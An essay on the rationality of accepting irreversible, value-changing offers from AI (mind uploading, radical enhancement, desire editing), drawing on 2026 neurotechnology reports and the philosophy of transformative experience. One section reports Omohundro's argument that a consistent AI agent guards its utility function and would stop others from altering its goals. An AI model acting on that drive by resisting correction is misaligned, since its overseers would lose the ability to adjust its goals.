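# Irreversible choices that change who we are, offered by AI, and their combined effect on humanity

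## What is being offered, and how decision theory would judge it

Philosophers have long been interested in technologies that would permanently alter a human mind, as have people who study the future of AI more recently. The best known is uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of the mind on a computer. Radical enhancement would raise a person's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. Other interventions would act directly on what a person wants. None of these is available today. Advanced AI may change that, because it could both speed up the science and make the offer itself.

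Suppose an AI system offers to upload a healthy woman of forty or to multiply her intelligence many times over. She is free to refuse, and everything the AI tells her is true. Can it be rational for her to accept a change she cannot undo, cannot imagine beforehand, and would afterwards judge by values the change itself had altered? And if the AI makes the same offer to everyone, could people each accept freely and for good reasons, yet together bring about a future that none of them endorses?

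### The range of options

The mildest option is moderate enhancement, such as somewhat better memory or attention, within or just above the range that people already show. A brain-computer interface goes further. It reads brain activity, and in some designs stimulates the brain, so that a person and a computer can exchange signals directly. Doctors use such implants to treat disability, but Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, consider giving them to people who are not ill. They conclude that this raises questions about who we are and ought to be, as well as practical pros and cons. No sharp line separates these enhancements from radical ones, but a person who can guess what her life would be like with a slightly better memory probably can't guess what it would be like with many times her present intelligence.

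Editing desires is a different sort of change, since it could leave all of a person's abilities intact. It might remove a craving, or make her content with work she now finds boring. Medicines that reduce the craving for alcohol already do a little of this, though the patient can stop taking them.

People have imagined two ways to upload a mind. In gradual replacement, surgeons or tiny machines would swap neurons one at a time for artificial parts that do the same job, perhaps while the person stayed awake, so there would be no single moment when the old brain stopped and the new one started. Destructive uploading would take the brain apart to copy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists now map the wiring of animal brains. They preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick,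 and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The wiring alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves, so an emulation would also need recordings made while the brain was alive.

Cheaper products can resemble uploading. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a survey from MIT Technology Review, includes "mindclones", software avatars that the futurist Martine Rothblatt hopes will one day be conscious, though companies can so far supply only unconscious ones. The difference between an avatar and an upload is roughly the one that Zanichelli and colleagues draw between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They illustrate this with a language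 model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The woman in the example is considering an emulation, but her family might find it very hard to tell apart from a good simulation.

### What exists in 2026

Implants have come furthest. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that China's medical regulator registered an implant called NEO on March 13, and that on July 13 a patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive an approved invasive interface commercially. A car accident ten years earlier had impaired the patient's hands, and the implant decodes brain signals to drive an external device that helps move them. In the United States, Neuralink won permission in November to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage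 trial that can support an application for approval. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company had worked with more than 30 participants by then, and its device remained investigational. Both companies aim to restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and neither sells implants to enhance the minds of healthy adults.

The nearest thing to an upload is a software replica of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed it driving a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the replica cannot form memories, because its connections do not change with experience. In September an international team published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, and hobbyists were soon connecting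 it to video games. This wiring covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains that "we have not uploaded flies". He describes a wiring map as essentially a large table that counts the connections from one neuron to another. The table omits how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Simple models fill those gaps with assumptions. One well-known fly simulation from 2024 gave every neuron identical properties and used a single constant, found by trial and error, to set the strength of all the connections. It still produced simple behaviors, which is impressive and suggests that much of a fly's behavior comes from its wiring. It is weaker evidence about people because,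 as Mineault notes, learning drives far more of the function of mammalian cortex.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, observes that biologists still have not managed to emulate the brain activity of a one-millimeter worm, even though they have long had its full wiring. No one has individually recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once; Zanichelli and colleagues put the best results at about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimeter of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers identified some 16,000 cells in it and have fully checked 104 neurons.

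The cost of mapping neurons is falling fast, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. But a human brain has tens of billions of neurons, so mapping one would still cost trillions of dollars at the lower price. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* presents human brain emulation as something that will happen, probably in a few decades. AI might well shorten that by taking over much of the research. It is hard to guess by how much, because Zanichelli and colleagues think the more serious shortage is of experimental data, which would still have to be collected.

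Nectome, a start-up, proposed to preserve brains so well that a later technology could upload them. Its early plan was to begin on terminally ill customers while they were still alive, under general anesthesia. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* took its title from the founder's own description. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018. *Afterlife* (Costandi, 2026) reports that the company still did not provide the service as of October 2026. It also cites a survey in which more than a quarter of American physicians found it at least somewhat plausible that preservation could make a future revival possible. Preservation is a bet on uploading by people with little to lose, whereas the healthy woman of forty has a great deal to lose and needs some way to weigh the choice.

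### Expected utility, in a small choice and a large one

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a standard method. Suppose the same woman is deciding whether to cycle to work or take the bus, and the forecast gives a 30 percent chance of rain. She rates a dry ride at 10, a wet ride at 2 and the bus at 6 in any weather. These numbers are utilities: they represent how strongly she prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

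EU(option) = Σ (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

The expected value of cycling is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the expected value of taking the bus is 6, so she should cycle. Cycling remains the better choice until the chance of rain reaches 50 percent, where the two options are equal.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive such numbers from preferences between gambles. The bus scores 6, halfway between 2 and 10, which means that she would be equally happy to take the bus for certain or to toss a coin between a wet ride and a dry one. The zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, as they can with temperature. The method works only if she can compare the outcomes and her comparisons are consistent with one another.

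For the upload, we can count death during the procedure as 0 and the life she will have if she refuses as 50, and assume the procedure has a 95 percent chance of working. She should accept if 0.95 times the utility of an uploaded life exceeds 50, that is, if she rates that life above about 52.6. But this calculation assumes three things that were true of the bicycle.

It assumes that she can value the outcomes now. She has been caught in the rain before and knows what it is worth to her to avoid it. Nobody has been an upload. If all she can honestly say is that the life might deserve any number from 10 to 200, the expected utility lies somewhere between 9.5 and 190, and the method recommends both accepting and refusing. (The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some ordinary choices already have this defect.)

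The formula also assumes that the person's values stay the same. A wet ride doesn't change what she thinks of wet rides. But an uploaded life might be worth 30 by her present values, which include her body and her garden, and 90 by the values she would hold afterwards. Using her present values gives 28.5, which favors refusing, while using her later values gives 85.5, which favors accepting. The formula doesn't specify which set of utilities to use, because people usually apply it to cases where there is only one. It also isn't obvious that the 30 and the 90 are on a common scale.

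Finally, it assumes that she will survive to live the uploaded life. She remains the same person throughout the bicycle ride, but destructive uploading might kill her and leave a copy, a possibility that Catherine Liang, another researcher at the McGovern Institute, calls catastrophic. Whether the copy would be her is a question about personal identity. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it would be, and values the uploaded life at the full 90 if it is hers and at 0 if it is someone else's. Then accepting is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 90, or about 43, and she should refuse. If she would care about a copy that isn't her somewhat as she would about a child, and so values its life at 40, accepting is worth about 62 and she should accept.

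Assigning probabilities, as a defender of the method might suggest, can deal with uncertainty about survival but not with changing values. The last calculation gave survival even odds, although no trial or scan could show whether those odds were right. But even if she knew for certain that the life is worth 30 to her now and would be worth 90 to her later, she would still not know which number to use.

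### Three ways of being unable to go back

All of this would matter less if she could try the new life for a month and return. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) adopts a definition under which a change is irreversible if its effects last long, undoing it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. The paper is about whole societies, but the definition also applies to a single person, for whom it covers two quite different situations.

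In one, return is physically impossible. No known process turns a sliced brain back into a living one. A later AI might grow a new brain from the scan, but whether that would count as going back depends on the clause about functional equivalents. Someone who thinks the upload was only a copy will think the new brain is a copy too.

In the other, going back is possible in principle but not in practice. A surgeon could take out an implant, but by then the woman may have a job, and perhaps a marriage, that she cannot keep without it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make the same point about electricity, which nobody could now abolish without enormous loss of life.

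Under their test, a change is practically irreversible if even a group with the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it could not do so. Because the test assumes the will, it leaves room for another sense of irreversibility, in which the change is easy to undo but the changed person doesn't want to undo it. Imagine a clinic that removes a man's desire for company so that he can work happily alone. It promises to restore the desire for free whenever he asks, but he never asks. An emigrant who comes to love her new country doesn't go home either, and we don't call emigration irreversible for that reason. The clinic's patient is different because the procedure acted on the very desire that would have made him go back. His contentment may be genuine, but it is poor evidence that he chose well, because he would be just as content if he had chosen badly.

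| Option | What is left of the original brain | What would make return hard | Would the changed person want to return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate enhancement | All of it | Loss of the benefit | Judges much as before |
| Brain-computer interface | Nearly all of it | Surgery, and a life that relies on the device | Probably judges much as before |
| Radical enhancement | Depends on the method | A life built on the new abilities | Unknown; values may have moved |
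| Editing of desires | Nearly all of it | Possibly nothing | Possibly never, because of the edit |
| Gradual replacement | Nothing, by the end | No known way to regrow it | Unknown |
| Destructive uploading | Slices and a data file | No known way to rebuild it | Unknown |

A guarantee of reversal, then, protects the woman against the first two kinds of irreversibility and does very little about the last.

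### One chooser and many

She gave refusing a utility of 50 on the assumption that her job, her friends and her town would carry on much as they are. If most people around her accept, that may stop being true. Suppose life as one of the few who refused is worth only 25 to her. An upload that she rates at 30 by her present values, with an expected utility of 28.5, would then be better than refusing, even though the upload itself has not improved. Everyone else may be in the same position. Each would then accept because the others have, and all of them would end up with 28.5 when they could have kept 50.

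No one in that story has miscalculated. So even a complete answer to whether one person can rationally accept the offer would not settle whether it is good that everyone accepts.

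## Choosing an experience you cannot imagine

Even if the AI made its offer to nobody else, the woman of forty could only guess that life as an upload was worth somewhere between 10 and 200. L. A. Paul argues that people in this position don't even have a guess, and she sees the same problem in some of the biggest decisions of ordinary life.

*Becoming a Vampire* (Paul, 2014), the opening chapter of the book *Transformative Experience*, describes a different one-time offer. One painless bite would make you immortal and enormously strong, though you would have to drink blood and avoid the sun. All your friends have accepted. They tell you that they would never go back, and that a mere human can't understand why. It is hard to decide in the natural way, by comparing the two lives and taking the better one, because you have lived only one of them and your friends now have the preferences of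 vampires.

Becoming a vampire would teach you what it is like to be one, which you cannot learn any other way. Paul calls this an epistemic transformation. Becoming a vampire would also change your core preferences or your sense of who you are, which is a personal transformation. An experience is transformative if it changes you in both ways.

Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show that experience can teach what study can't. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has read everything that science knows about color. When she walks out and sees a red fire engine, she learns what red looks like. Paul's more everyday example is durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. Someone who has never tasted it can't choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers. She can toss a coin, because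 little depends on what she eats for breakfast.

Being unable to imagine an experience matters especially when the choice is whether to have a first child. Parents become attached to a particular child, whose character they can't know beforehand, and the attachment often changes what they care about. Paul thinks a childless woman who pictures herself holding her baby is in a sense making up what it would be like.

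### The argument in steps

Paul's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally, a person must maximize expected value, which requires a value for each possible outcome.
2. In a choice about her own life, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like for her to live it.
3. She can judge that value only by imagining the life from the inside, and she can imagine only the kinds of experience she has already had.
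4. A transformative experience is of a kind she has not had.
5. So she has no value for it, and she can't rationally accept or refuse it on the basis of what it would be like.

Even if Paul's would-be parent is certain to become a parent, she doesn't know how much she would like being one, so she faces more than ordinary uncertainty about what will happen.

The argument also relies on a particular view of utilities. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains that Paul treats them as real mental states that a person consults when deciding. Many economists treat them only as a summary of what someone prefers. On their view, a woman who prefers the upload is rational if her preferences are consistent, whether or not she can imagine it. That may be a correct definition of rationality, but it doesn't help a woman who is still trying to work out what to prefer.

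### From vampires to enhancements

Transhumanists, who want humanity to take charge of its own evolution, usually present enhancement as the rational thing to do. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, use Paul's work against them. They argue from three premises:

1. A choice is normatively rational only if the chooser takes enough substantial information into account.
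2. By definition, nobody can get that much information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
3. Some human enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

They conclude that in some cases it may be impossible in principle to make a normatively rational decision to enhance oneself.

To support the claim about enhancements, they contrast losing a limb, which many people have described, with having an IQ of 500, which nobody has ever had. They compare our position to that of people before the first astronauts. Astronauts have since reported an "overview effect", a powerful sense of connection to the whole Earth when they see it from space. Going to space doesn't always make life better. After returning from the Moon, Buzz Aldrin found no project worth his effort and struggled with alcoholism for years. Later astronauts could read such reports before they flew, but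 the view still changed many of them. Being an upload might be even less familiar, since an upload would have no body in the usual sense, would not have to die of old age, and could perhaps merge with other minds.

The conclusion covers only some enhancements, and "normatively rational" means choosing what will probably turn out best by one's own values. Lyreskog and McKeown allow that it might be rational to enhance oneself to explore new states of mind, to change for the sake of changing, or to fit in with a group that has already enhanced itself. Fitting in is close to what moved everyone from 50 to 28.5 in the earlier story of many choosers. They see little reason to ban such enhancements, because we don't ban parenthood or trips to the Moon, and they would rather give people more help in deciding.

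They also think it can be rational to refuse, because a person who refuses keeps a life she knows. This is true of the first person to get the offer but less true of the last, because refusing would leave her the only ordinary human among the enhanced, which she has never been.

The premise about information looks too strong. Lyreskog and McKeown defend it with a game show in which a contestant must choose between a fluffy orange box and a shiny purple one. Both contain money, but one contains much more. They say she can't choose rationally because she knows nothing that bears on which box is better. But it would be rational for her to take either box and foolish to leave with neither. Ignorance is a serious problem for the woman considering an upload because she already has a life she likes, and the uploaded life might be far worse.

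The premise that is supposed to be true by definition depends on an unstated further step. Paul defines an epistemic transformation by a person's inability to know beforehand what the experience is like. Lyreskog and McKeown need a different claim, that the person can't know enough to choose well. Most of the replies to Paul rely on that difference.

### Knowing part of it beforehand

Some critics think we know more about new experiences than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several of their arguments. Harman points out that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Krishnamurthy makes a similar case for babysitting, and even for raising a cat. Sharadin starts from plain facts about parenthood, such as the loss of sleep and money. Graduate students already know how both of those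 feel, so they can use these familiar feelings to imagine part of what parenthood is like.

Paul replies that Harman may have known what parenthood would be like, in which case it wasn't transformative for her, though it can be for others. This reply is consistent, but it concedes a lot, since a great many people have looked after small children. Paul has a better reply about subjective value, the value that comes from what living the outcome is like. The part that a person can't anticipate might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything she can anticipate. For example, a student who knows all about lost sleep still doesn't know how she will feel about her child.

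Amy Kind argues instead that imagination comes in degrees. If you can imagine babysitting for an evening, you can gradually scale that up to imagining being a parent, and some people will do this better than others. Nomy Arpaly adds that imagination often fails because we overlook details. Few of us have noticed, for example, that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. On this view, we could know what a transformative experience is like if we were better at imagining.

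In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) agrees that practice helps us imagine new experiences but doubts that it can let us imagine them fully. She invites anyone who disagrees to tell a veteran that they know what fighting in Vietnam was like because they have seen a graphic film.

Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But we may still be wrong about some very important experiences. People with serious conditions, from paraplegia to cancer, consistently rate their own well-being higher than healthy people imagine theirs would be with the same condition. All of this research concerns things that have happened to many people.

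### Trusting people who have tried it

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that Mary can't know what red looks like before she sees it, but argue that she could still know whether seeing it would be good. In their main example, a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" in which customers undergo some extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and thousands have been inside and all greatly valued the experience. Mary should obviously go in, although she has no idea what will happen to her there. Similarly, most of us have never suffered extreme torture but know that we should avoid it.

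Behavior, like testimony, can be evidence of how good an experience is. A dog that races along a beach with its tail wagging is clearly enjoying itself, and we can tell this without knowing what it is like to be a dog. So a person can estimate the value of an experience without being able to imagine it, and decision theory requires only the value.

Dougherty and his co-authors also warn that Paul's argument may prove too much. Someone who accepts a first date has some chance of becoming a parent as a result. If one outcome that can't be assigned a value makes the whole calculation impossible, she can't rationally accept the date either, or do nearly anything else.

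In correspondence with Dougherty and his co-authors, Paul conceded that it can be rational to trust the customers of the closet. She still objects to relying on testimony in large decisions, partly because the chooser may lose her authenticity. She thinks a person should shape her life by her own understanding of what she is choosing. Suppose a woman has always expected motherhood to make her miserable, but has a child simply because she has learned that doing so will maximize her utility. Paul finds this bizarre. Dougherty and his co-authors don't, because the woman has learned something about how well motherhood would satisfy her own preferences and is acting on those preferences. They think authenticity requires her to aim at what she herself wants, wherever she gets her evidence.

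That seems right about the closet, because its customers come out with the same tastes they had when they went in. It is less convincing when the experience changes the person describing it. Paul asks us to suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy and content. Experts could then predict quite accurately that you would be content too, but this would be no reason to have one. Similarly, if vampires enjoy being vampires, you would probably enjoy it once you were one. But the bite may have made them enjoy it, just as the clinic that removed a man's desire for company also made him content.

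Paul's remaining worry is that people often disagree about transformative experiences. Sarah Moss, whose work is also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why statistics may not fix this. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't apply the 50 percent figure to herself. Moss also argues that a woman who hasn't ruled out declining doesn't know that her chance is 50 percent, because she may belong to a group with a different rate. With parenthood, it is often unclear which groups matter or who belongs to them. Moss's argument therefore supports Paul's conclusion even if Paul's critics are right about imagination.

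But calculating expected utility requires only reasonable probabilities, which need not amount to knowledge. If a fifth of women decline an epidural, the rate of miraculous experiences among the rest must be 60 percent. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline can then put her chance of one at 35 percent, halfway between 10 and 60. She can do this because she knows which trait matters and how common it is. Sometimes we know neither, and Moss points to this as the more serious difficulty.

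### The first person to be uploaded

The first person to be uploaded would lack most of this help. No one could tell her whether she would like it, and an AI could make a forecast but would have no earlier cases to learn from. Even the hundredth person would have reason to worry about Moss's problem, because the first volunteers would probably be people who were dying or had wanted to be uploaded for years, and she might not be like them.

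She could still learn a little by watching how others behave. Scientists would presumably upload animals first, and an emulated dog that ran to greet people would be a better sign than one that lay still. The fruit fly replica of 2026 is much too simple to be reassuring. She also couldn't learn from a dog about the parts of the change that matter most to a person, such as copying herself or joining her mind to someone else's.

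Similar experiences may help more than the vampire case suggests. If an emulation reproduced the workings of her brain, and engineers connected it to a good simulated body, her first morning as an upload might feel much like any other, assuming that an upload would feel anything at all. She could imagine it by remembering yesterday morning. Her memories would help much less if she ran a thousand times faster than other people, or merged with them. "Uploading" could mean any of these, so she should ask the AI which version it is offering.

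Sometimes a rough idea of the value is enough. The woman's range includes her threshold of about 52.6, so she can't tell whether to accept. If the same offer went to a patient with a week to live, for whom refusing is worth only 5, the threshold would drop to about 5.3. That is below the entire range, so the patient could accept without knowing the exact value. Rachel McKinnon makes a similar argument that someone whose present life is bad enough can rationally choose gender transition without knowing exactly what it will be like.

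But the patient's reasoning depends on the bottom of the range being 10. Death counts as 0 on this scale, and a life of constant pain from a badly connected simulated body would be far below that. The experience of billions of parents gives us a fairly good idea of how bad parenthood can get, but nobody has such evidence for the first upload. Paul's argument seems to me hardest to answer in that case.

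### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks such choices can still be rational if we ask a different question. You may not know whether you would enjoy being a vampire, but you may know whether you want to find out. You can rationally accept the bite if you value the discovery for its own sake, or refuse it if you would rather stay as you are. Paul suggests the same approach to parenthood, where you choose which future self to discover.

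*Choosing to be changed* distinguishes two versions of this idea. In the strong version, discovery is the only rational basis for choosing a transformative experience. In the weak version, which Paul accepts, a person may have other reasons too, but the only value she can consider in the experience itself is that of discovering it. The paper's example is Julia, an English doctor who may volunteer at a hospital in wartime Syria. She can't know what it will be like, but she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need. Those commitments seem a much better reason to go than curiosity about who she will become, and she could explain them to her family.

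Paul's proposal to base the choice on whether we want to discover what an experience is like works best when little can go wrong. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds an important grain of truth in it for someone trying a new taste in a safe environment, with no important objective values at stake. Uploading one's mind is very different, because the risks are high and important values are at stake.

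Suppose the woman thinks a successful upload has a 90 percent chance of giving her a life worth 60 and a 10 percent chance of giving her one worth −500. The average is 4. If discovery is worth another 10 to her, the total is 14, and after allowing for the risk that the procedure fails, accepting is worth 13.3. Her present life is worth 50, so she should keep it. If she counts only discovery, accepting is worth 9.5 and refusing is worth nothing, so she should accept, even if the bad outcome were ten times worse.

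If Paul says that the woman ought to take the −500 into account, then the woman is again putting values on lives she can't imagine, which Paul said she could not do. Paul makes an exception for plainly horrible experiences, since nobody has to imagine what a shark attack feels like to know that it would be bad. The upload doesn't fit this exception, because it might be horrible or wonderful. Discovery doesn't distinguish a horrible upload from a wonderful one either, because even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation", as Paul writes in a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*.

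Villiger reports other objections. If the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, it should also outweigh the value of discovery. Discovery also does little to help someone choose between two transformative options. A woman choosing between an upload that gives her a simulated body and one that merges her with other minds would discover something either way. Agnes Callard objects that Paul gives us no way to value one revelation above another.

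Curiosity can still be a real reason, and some people are very curious. But most advocates of enhancement argue instead that life would be better, and wanting to find out whether that is true doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Being changed by the choice itself

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, thinks philosophers have been worrying about the wrong cases. In what she calls an event-based transformative choice, an event that follows the choice changes you, as when a blind person has an operation and then learns to see. In a choice-based one, the choosing itself changes you. She argues that standard theories of rational choice can handle event-based choices.

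One of her examples is Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when an operation partly restored his sight. Before the operation, she suggests, he could have reasoned that seeing had perhaps a 50 percent chance of being thrilling, a 35 percent chance of being confusing and depressing, and a 10 percent chance of being scary. He had been thrilled, depressed and scared before, so he could give each a rough value. Suppose these values are 90, 30 and 20, his current life is worth 50, and there is a 5 percent chance that he stays at 50. The expected value of the operation is 60, which is more than 50, so he should have it.

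Chang also thinks that Paul gives too much weight to how things feel. Gaining sight could bring May closer to his family and make him more independent, and he could value both without knowing what seeing is like. Similarly, prospective parents are mostly deciding whether to bring a person into the world, and only partly what they themselves will experience.

She supports the idea of rough values with some extreme comparisons. She argues, for example, that you can know having a child is better than being skinned alive. That shows parenthood has some value you can estimate. But the usual alternative to having a child is a decent life without children, and an estimate that settles her comparison can be too rough to help with that choice.

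Chang makes an exception for experiences that consist only of using a basic capacity no human has ever used. She thinks becoming a vampire is plausibly such a case, and that neither testimony nor knowledge of the usual range of human responses would help much with it. An upload that remembers, talks and sees would mostly be using old capacities, so by her test a person could give becoming one a rough value. Direct access to another mind might fall under the exception. Chang regards such cases as too fanciful to matter much for the choices people normally face. That was reasonable in 2015, but the AI in this example is offering such experiences.

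Chang is more interested in choices in which a person changes by committing herself. In her example, a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her comfortable life to volunteer in a war zone, and Chang thinks the decision may change who the surgeon is before she has treated a single patient. This can happen when the surgeon's existing reasons don't settle the choice, for example because the options are "on a par", which means that they can be compared but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She can then put her will behind one option, which creates a new reason to take it. But if her existing reasons favor one option, she can't make the other one right just by committing to it.

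The woman of forty could settle her problem by committing herself only if the upload and her present life really are on a par, and her trouble is that she doesn't know how they compare. She would not learn by committing herself whether the upload was worth 10 or 200, but doing so might still change her. Suppose she accepts, tells her husband and leaves her job, and the clinic closes before anyone has scanned her brain. She is physically unchanged, but she has become someone who was ready to leave, and both she and her husband know it.

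## Choosing when the choice changes your values

Suppose the clinic's AI now offers the forty-year-old woman radical enhancement instead of an upload, and can let her know exactly what the enhanced life would contain and how it would feel. That removes the difficulty Paul raised, but she still has a problem because enhancement would change what she values. She now cares most about her family and her garden, but once enhanced she would care most about a kind of mathematics that no human can follow.

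Suppose she rates her present life at 10 and would still rate it at 10 if she kept it. She now rates the enhanced life at 4, because it leaves little time for the family or the garden, but once enhanced she would rate it at 15. (These numbers are unrelated to those for the upload.) She could judge by the values she has now, by those she would have later, by a standard that is correct whoever is judging, or by some combination of the first two.

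### Judging by present values

Most people would probably tell her to choose by the values she has, since she has no others yet. She would then refuse, because 10 is more than 4. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that a consistent agent would do this anyway. The paper is about AI systems, but its reasoning applies to anything that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent compares actions by how well their results score on its current utility function. Changing that function is one possible action. Its future self would then pursue the new goals, usually at the expense of the old ones, so the change scores badly and the agent avoids it.

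In a talk on the same subject, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and a malicious arsonist who could give it the goal of burning them. The agent would then destroy books, which is worse than neglecting them, so it has a strong reason to stop the arsonist from changing its goals.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a peculiar goal about its own stored utility function, such as wanting that function to have the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. In a case he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its rivals so that they leave it alone. In each case the agent changes its goals because the change serves the goals it already has. Similarly, a cancer researcher who wanted a cure above everything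 else might accept enhancement to find one, even if she would afterwards lose interest in medicine.

We can use the argument to predict what a consistent agent will do, but not to show that its values are worth keeping. If the arsonist succeeded, the new book-burning agent would guard its goal just as carefully. By the same reasoning, the enhanced woman would refuse an offer to change her back. Someone who always judges by her present values will defend whatever values she happens to have when an offer comes.

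Unlike Omohundro's agents, people also often want their values to change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who cares only about serious things and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to be a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail, and he knows that spending more time with her will make him so. Giang could follow this preference about his preferences, but Pettigrew sees two difficulties. First, what we want to want may change along with what we want. A new parent, for example, may both love being a parent and be glad to love it. Second, when the two conflict, Giang could just as well restore consistency by giving up his wish to be frivolous. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that readers may think following preferences about preferences deserves more than the three pages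 Pettigrew gives it.

### Enhancement and growing up

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement but argues we should refuse the radical kind. Blackford (2021) sets out Agar's case and replies to it in *Destiny and Desire*. Agar calls a change transformative if it alters someone's mind or body in a way that warrants a significant change in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. Things she rightly treasured before may be worth much less to her afterwards. He thinks values are relative to a species, and that humans should judge enhancement by human values. On this view, if someone would be glad afterwards that she chose radical enhancement, that proves little, because the enhancement would have changed the standard she judges by.

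Blackford replies that people make choices like this all the time, when they have children, join the army or train as doctors. Children generally want to grow up, even if they vaguely sense that adults have different priorities. Adult life must look rather poor by a nine-year-old's values, since adults have more work and less free time. If a change of values were enough reason to reject an option, the child ought to refuse to grow up.

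Blackford still thinks we have no real alternative to acting on our present values, but those values include some openness to being changed. They would automatically rule out enhancement only if they included a belief that our values should stay as they are, and he doubts many people hold that belief. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all changes of value, but it doesn't help the woman decide whether to welcome this one. She may be happy to become a different person over the next twenty years and still dread becoming someone who is bored by her children.

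The comparison with childhood is also less neutral than it looks, because adults who approve of growing up have already done it and judge it by adult standards. Enhanced people would presumably approve of enhancement by their own standards in the same way. A fairer defense of growing up would appeal to things a child can already appreciate, such as adults' freedom to go where they like and the love most of them still have for the people they loved at nine. Agar could say that a child grows into values that other humans share, while the enhanced woman would lose those values. The strength of his objection would then depend on how much of what she cares about would survive.

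### Working towards values you do not yet grasp

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people often work towards new values over years, so we misdescribe such changes when we picture a single moment of choice between two sets of values. Her example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is someone who aspires to be a wine connoisseur but can't yet taste, in her first sips, what she hopes to appreciate. She continues because she believes there is something good there, though she has only a vague and indirect sense of it and expects to understand it better as she learns. Callard calls this kind of provisional reason "proleptic". She thinks becoming a parent is often similar, since the decision usually comes in the middle of a long period of thinking and learning about it.

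The aspiring wine connoisseur is rational because she is trying to learn, and she can stop if it turns out that there was nothing to appreciate. She isn't simply following her present values, because she doesn't care about fine wine yet, and she can't be following her later values, because she doesn't have them yet.

Blackford borrows Callard's contrast between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to a role that she has seen others fill, while a young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" has no definite idea of what she will become. Blackford considers radical enhancement a dangerous adventure until there are enhanced people to learn from. That uncertainty wouldn't worry the woman in the present example, who already knows what her life would be like. But if the AI gave her a love of mathematics overnight, she would miss the learning that comes with slowly growing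 to love it. Ten years of study would give her many chances to notice whether she was discovering something good or just drifting away from her family.

Callard's account therefore favors slow changes over sudden ones. It is less helpful for choosing which values to work towards, because people can join a cult in the same way, trusting at each stage that it will make sense later.

### Judging by later values

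Some choices should clearly be based on later preferences. Pettigrew imagines ordering ice cream on Monday for delivery on Friday. He prefers lemon sorbet on Monday but will prefer dark chocolate by Friday, so he should order the chocolate. He also recalls telling his brother, who hated broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother replied that he didn't want to like it, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The reply is funny because the brother wants to enjoy his food at every age, and learning to like broccoli would only change which foods he enjoys.

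One could try to treat every change of values this way by assuming that all a person really wants is to have, at each moment, whatever she favors then. On that assumption, the woman should accept the enhancement, because she rates her present life at 10 and would rate the enhanced life at 15 while living it.

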